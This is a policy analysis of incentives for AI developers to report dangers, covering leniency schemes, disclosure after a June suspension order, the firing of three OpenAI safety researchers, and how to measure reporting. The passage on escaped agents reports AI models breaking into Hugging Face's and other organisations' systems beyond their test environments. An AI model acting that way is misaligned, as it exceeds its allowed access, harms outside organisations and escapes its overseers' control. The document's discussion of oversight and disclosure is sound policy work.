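Competition authorities have long offered leniency to companies that confess to price-fixing. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity from prosecution to the first member of a cartel to come forward before an investigation began. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Miller (2009) applied a statistical model to 20 years of American cartel cases and estimated that the change raised the rate of detection by about 60% and reduced the formation of new cartels by a similar proportion. These figures depend on the model's assumptions because nobody can count undetected cartels.

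Cartel leniency works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer that alone knows about a danger has no such fear. Its position is closer to a cartel member's when a partner or several employees also know, or when rivals are likely to find the same flaw.

A government could offer AI developers leniency without promising to leave a dangerous model on sale. If a developer reported a danger within, say, 72 hours and helped test it, officials could agree to try a filter or restricted access before suspending the model, unless those measures would clearly fail. They could also waive fines for the reported flaw. A developer would lose this protection if it had hidden the danger earlier or lied about it.

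Ending suspensions sooner would also reward developers for reporting. In the model, a developer is better off reporting if the loss from a suspension after a report is less than 36 units, because half of 36 is 18. If the 100 units represent an 18-day suspension like the one in June, and each day causes the same loss, a suspension after a report would have to last less than about six and a half days. An early test of the developer's repair, with a deadline for lifting the order, could therefore encourage reports almost as well as a lower risk of suspension.

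### Disclosure since June

Developers have continued to publish damaging information about their own models. In September, three months after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed its "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, knowing that officials might use the rating to justify a restriction. This is some evidence that developers have not generally become more secretive. But system cards (the documents that describe a model's tests and risks) are no longer entirely voluntary, because California now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on new frontier models when they release them.

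The disclosures about escaped AI agents are more informative. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outside party had broken into its systems, according to Representative Casar's office, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI had good reason to come forward, since Hugging Face was already investigating. Anthropic then reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It also encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

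Anthropic's disclosure is the better sign of willingness to report, because the company searched for the incidents and announced them itself. But OpenAI's announcement had already made such incidents a public issue, and the affected organisations might eventually have noticed them. The disclosure also came after the harm, and it does not show that Anthropic would be equally open about a dangerous capability if it could lose a profitable product as a result.

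Members of Congress thought OpenAI had disclosed too little. The company had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the Hugging Face incident independently, and METR published its findings on 26 August. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and limited the data to one week of the agents' operation. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office called OpenAI's 31 August reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs. The office also said the reply revealed significant security errors, including poor isolation of the test environment. Companies could conclude from this exchange that partial openness brings more criticism, though OpenAI would probably have been criticized for silence too.

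Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, but it is largely true of incidents with no outside victim.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

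OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not publicly described the specific violations.

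The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking information to the press about whether staff could monitor OpenAI's newer models. Their explanations differ:

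- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior staff supported this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.
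- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The two sides agree that the dispute is about the handling of information but disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidentiality but no clear policy on what to tell an outside auditor. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified.

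The researchers warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers know OpenAI's culture well, but they also have a personal stake in the dispute. The fear could spread even if OpenAI acted properly, because remaining staff do not know what conduct to avoid. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI could do both without revealing anything about the dismissals.

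California's whistleblower law would probably not protect conversations with METR, since METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. It could protect an employee who raised concerns with a manager about the kind of danger the law covers. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI dismissed the three employees to avoid a government order. The case is therefore poor evidence of how intervention affects disclosure, but it shows that governments may lose information if employees become afraid to work closely with auditors.

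### Measuring the effect

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of how the June order affected disclosure. Counting system cards or incident announcements would not be enough to isolate its effect, because developers released more capable models after June, testers found new kinds of failure, and the EU began enforcing its rules in August. Any of these could have increased the number of disclosures even if companies had become less candid about each danger.

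A good study would compare what developers knew with what they reported. Auditors with access to internal test records could select serious findings from before and after 12 June, then check whether the developer told the government about each one, how many days it took, and whether the report included enough detail to reproduce the problem. They should also count the tests each developer ran, in case it had avoided looking for dangers. Developers less exposed to American orders, such as those with less capable models, would provide a comparison group.

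Suppose auditors identified 40 serious findings from the period before the order and 40 from the period after it, and developers had reported 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. The reporting rate would have fallen from 75% to 50%. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 5 to 45 percentage points, which would be some evidence of a decline but not a precise measure of its size. The true uncertainty would be larger because findings from the same company are related.

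From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of reported incidents. The first summary will combine the reports and remove companies' names, so readers may not be able to tell which reports came before the order and which came after. It also will not count dangers that developers found but did not report.
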